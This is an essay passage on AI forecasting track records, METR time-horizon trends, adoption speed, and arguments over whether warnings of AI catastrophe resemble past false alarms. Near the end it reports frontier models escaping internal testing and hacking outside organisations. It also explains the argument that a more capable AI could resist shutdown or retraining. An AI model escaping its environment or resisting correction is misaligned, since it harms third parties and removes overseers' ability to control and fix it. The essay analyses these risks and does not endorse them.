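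The boldest predictions still tend to fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, collects the most prominent public claims. Four of the five settled by August were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would soon make radiologists obsolete.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI becoming far more capable than people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 75%, the scenario runs about a third too fast, which is a much smaller error than Simon's.

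Mathematics has produced the biggest surprise. In mid-2025, AI made headlines by reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem of all, which an Anthropic employee proved working with the company's internal models.

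*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems when the company released results on 372 of them in October. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. Solving that many would be an astonishing career for a human mathematician, but the model usually failed.

### When a halt would be the break with the past

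On some measures, the historical pattern is rapid growth. Sceptics who predict that this growth will stop are therefore claiming that this time is different, although sceptics usually present themselves as defending the pattern.

The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time of the longest horizon at about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November 2026 update found that the best models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every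 3.6 months. The horizon has kept growing, but not at a steady rate. Doubling every 210 days multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

METR's own staff have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

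A claim that the growth will slow can be reasonable if it explains why, as the post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) does. Much of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. AI companies could raise spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a large share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget, so the post expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has a year left.

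The trend is also hard to measure for the most capable models. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model properly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (*y* is the vertical axis of a graph) that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. METR measures task length in hours, which are a real unit, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big a gain in ability as going from 20 hours to 40. Someone who extends METR's line to a month or a year is therefore predicting task lengths, and needs a further argument to predict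 human-level AI.

The kind of task matters too, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. METR's update added tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This looks a little like the weakness behind the AI winters, when success on one kind of problem didn't carry over to others. But the range of problems AI can handle has kept widening for years, whereas the older methods stopped making progress.

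The same trend is evidence against the sudden leap that some researchers expect when AI becomes good enough to improve itself. Greenblatt noted that by August 2025 AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and their biggest training runs, yet progress that year had involved no very large jumps. But that was before the results in mathematics and before AI companies credited AI with much of their progress. In late November 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's recent gains (Faridi 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

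Self-improvement doesn't necessarily produce a leap, though. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab needs increasing research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may be providing some of that effort. Newsroom America adds that a METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, but the published version is so heavily redacted that outsiders can hardly check it.

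### How quickly people will use it

Todd's forecasters did correctly predict that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect this to continue for a long time. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity, which changed almost everything, but gradually. A better model can appear overnight, but companies then have to build products with it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they operate. People also have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the main effects to take decades, however capable the models become.

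Electricity is a good example of the delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to get much benefit.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that AI is already spreading unusually fast, because individual workers, including doctors and lawyers, start using it without waiting for their institutions. It also argued that the most important adoption happens inside the AI companies. If AI takes over AI research, a few firms can develop far more capable systems while hospitals and banks are still deciding what to buy, and those systems could then help these institutions adopt them.

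The evidence on adoption partly supports each side. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks three years after ChatGPT's release, by Todd's account, while electric motors needed nearly two decades to supply a similar share of factory power. The two measures are very different, and using AI for part of a task is much easier than rewiring a factory, but AI's early spread still looks fast. The harder stage is reorganising work so that AI can do whole jobs, and there the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

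The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint essay in November 2025, members of both agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can match people at almost everything, and that such a system would not be normal. Slow adoption at hospitals and banks is therefore weak evidence of how soon one might arrive. Adoption inside the AI companies is better evidence, and Kavukcuoglu says AI is already helping to build its successors at Google DeepMind.

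## Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe

An AI system that could match people at almost everything might be dangerous, and some researchers fear that such systems could kill everyone. Sceptics reply that people have always raised alarms about new technology and the alarms have proved false.

### The record of false alarms

The best-known comparison is between fears of AI doom and fears about coffee. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and formerly Meta's AI chief, has made it, as the blogger algon33 notes. In December 1675 Charles II of England declared that coffee houses had "produced very evil and dangerous effects" and ordered them to close the following month, but he withdrew the order before it took effect. A podcast transcript on HumanProgress traces some 500 years of fears that coffee ruined people's health and made them politically dangerous.

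Ben Landau-Taylor gives a much better version of the argument, without claiming that people always panic, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). According to the essay, the Industrial Revolution caused no popular fear that technology would end civilisation, and neither did trains and electric light, even as they changed daily life. Such fears became common only after the First World War. Since then people have expected the end to come from bombers, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, and now from AI.

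Landau-Taylor thinks these fears all spread in much the same way. Somebody first argues, usually correctly, that a process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. The error comes in the next step, when somebody describes vividly, on much weaker assumptions, how this could happen within a decade or two. Campaigners and journalists then drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed.

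This is a good reason not to be too impressed by how many people are worried, or how eminent they are. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned the British parliament of what would follow "when the next war comes, and European civilisation is wiped out", mainly by air power. But it's a much weaker reason to dismiss the arguments, and Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. Landau-Taylor wrote in April 2026 that the technology of the time did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but AI systems have since solved dozens of open problems in mathematics and broken out of their test environments.

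Landau-Taylor's scoring also makes the record look cleaner than it is. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population and burned cities from the air, much as Baldwin's generation had feared, but it counts as a false alarm because civilisation survived. Pollution counts as one too, although rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers by making industry pay for it. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will look false afterwards. Nobody has fought the war that would test nuclear winter, so the essay relies on smoke from burning oil wells in 1991, which didn't rise as predicted, and from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which cleared faster than the models implied.

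### Why a list of false alarms proves little

Scott Alexander replied to the coffee comparison in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024). He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. He parodied the reasoning by concluding that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to say that halibut weren't fish.

A long list of false alarms might do better, by reminding people how often panics come to nothing, but it is useful only if somebody shows that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. People have ignored many dangers too. Tobacco killed many smokers, and leaded petrol poisoned many children, before most people worried enough about either. Alexander thinks nobody has shown that false alarms are more common, and that doing so may be impossible. It would be hard, because somebody would have to decide what counts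 as an alarm and how many people must ignore a danger before it counts as ignored.

How somebody chose an example also affects how much it counts as evidence. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. Suppose a hundred things help to decide a war, and somebody looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory mentions that Russia has good tanks. The listener learns only that Russia is ahead on at least one of them, which was nearly certain anyway. If the speaker had picked tanks at random, they would be slightly stronger evidence. People who mention coffee have picked it because the fear now looks absurd. This is selection on the outcome again, as in Reinhart and Rogoff's list of booms that ended in crisis, except that here it makes the new case look safer.

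Alexander admits that people on his own side argue this way too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander once found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is impossible. He later thought it had the same weakness as the coffee argument, because experts have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible. At most, Rutherford's mistake refutes people who are completely certain, and few people are.

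Even a perfect count of how many past alarms proved false would give sceptics only limited support. If 95 of every 100 had proved false, a new one would still have a 5% chance of being right, which is high if the alarm is about everyone dying. But most of the alarms counted would concern much smaller harms, so the 5% figure wouldn't apply to extinction.

Some of the mocked warnings were also partly right. In "The Doomers Were Right" (October 2025), algon33 points out that coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce how much people memorised, as Socrates had feared. The post is less convincing when it claims, without evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. algon33 still thinks that books, looms and coffee houses were worth having, and that the people who warned against them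 got many details wrong and underrated the benefits. These cases are a reason to take warnings of particular harms more seriously than the sceptics do. They are less relevant to warnings of extinction, because humanity survived all of these harms and could enjoy the benefits afterwards.

### What human survival can show

Every warning of human extinction whose date has passed has been false. But the record would look the same however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

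*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers the case of a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among 200 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 100, and people would survive it on ten of those. That would leave 110 planets with people, of which only ten, or about 9%, had an eruption in their past. Anyone who estimated the risk from these survivors' histories would get 9%, when the true figure was 50%. The error grows as the eruption gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the paper concludes that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

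Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that long survival is itself evidence of low risk, and that over a long enough record this cancels the bias Ćirković and colleagues describe. For example, suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of total destruction every thousand years, and another 1,000 each have a 1% chance. After ten thousand years, about one of the dangerous planets and 904 of the safer ones would still have people on them. None of the survivors would find a total destruction in their past, but almost all of them would be right to think they lived on a safer planet. The argument seems right for dangers that have been present throughout the record.

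Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk of extinction is *μ* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, *μt* is about 14.3, and the chance of surviving that long is about 0.6 in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. Dating our species from older fossils lowers the limit further.

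| Record of survival | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a selection effect could have misled them. Only a species that has developed science can study its own past. Developing science might take a long time, so scientists might find a long history behind them even if the risk of extinction had been high. In the simplest model, allowing for this raised the 1-in-14,000 limit by a factor of only about 1.2, because if extinction had been very likely, the few species that developed science would mostly have done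 so early and would see a short history behind them. The limit fails only if developing science quickly is practically impossible. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

However, a record of survival can limit estimates of risk only for causes that were present throughout it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they carried an extinction risk of about 1 in 35 a year, the same formula would give humanity a 10% chance of surviving that long, so the record rules out only enormous risks. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than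 four times their 1-in-14,000 limit. AI more capable than its makers does not yet exist, so *t* is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of having survived so far, whatever the risk.

### Whether people could learn from the first failure

Since the record can't settle the question, those who expect a catastrophe need a reason why AI would be different. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer one in their book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025). People made earlier technologies safe largely by surviving their failures. When an aeroplane crashed, investigators found out why and engineers changed the design. But if a system more capable than its makers turned out to have aims that conflicted with theirs, it could foresee their attempts to switch it off or retrain it and prevent them. People might not survive that first failure to correct it. The makers could practise on weaker systems,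 but a weaker system might behave well only because it had no chance of winning a conflict with them.

This claim is much more specific than "AI is dangerous". It holds that people have made new technologies safe in the end because they survived the failures and learned from them, and that this could stop working with AI because the technology could resist correction, which coffee and trains could not do. For the claim to be true, somebody has to build such a system, its aims have to conflict with human ones, and it has to be able to turn its intelligence into enough power to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. People must also have learned too little from the failures of earlier systems.

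Many critics disagree with the last of these. They expect AI to fail in small ways often enough for people to learn from the failures before the stakes become so high. LeCun has compared making AI safe with making jet engines reliable, which took engineers decades of gradual refinement.

The best evidence so far for this reply comes from summer 2026, when serious but survivable failures led to changes. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped internal testing and hacked other organisations, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to PBS, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

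Both companies had known for years that models might escape, but they failed to prevent it. Lessons from an accident may also come too late. At the pace of METR's November figures, the length of task that AI can do grows about tenfold during a year-long investigation, so the fixes may arrive for a model that is already out of date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies, said that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, which would make them slow to learn even from clear warnings.

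Small failures have already happened, so critics are probably right that they will come before any large one. But a fix that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones, and nobody can test whether it does until those models exist.

### Opinion in late 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying in a post that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. It said the difference this time was "not obviously the argument" but its reach and the political climate.

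Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems' aims match what people want), publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the current risk low.

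A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly 150 times the 1-in-14,000 limit on natural risks. That limit doesn't cover new technology, so the two figures are compatible. But Hubinger's number is a personal judgement that isn't based on a count of past cases, so it's only as good as the reasons for it. It is still hard to dismiss as advertising, because few companies would promote a product by saying they have no plan for controlling it.

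LeCun still thinks these fears are wrong. In May he called them "extremely destructive" and said they were harming teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That harm would be a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon echoed the call. Two days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigations into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). This is the weakest form of the argument from false alarms, and global warming is a particularly bad example because the world has warmed.

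Trump's tone later softened. In a CBS interview in November, he said the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He still opposed any international rules that might stifle AI.
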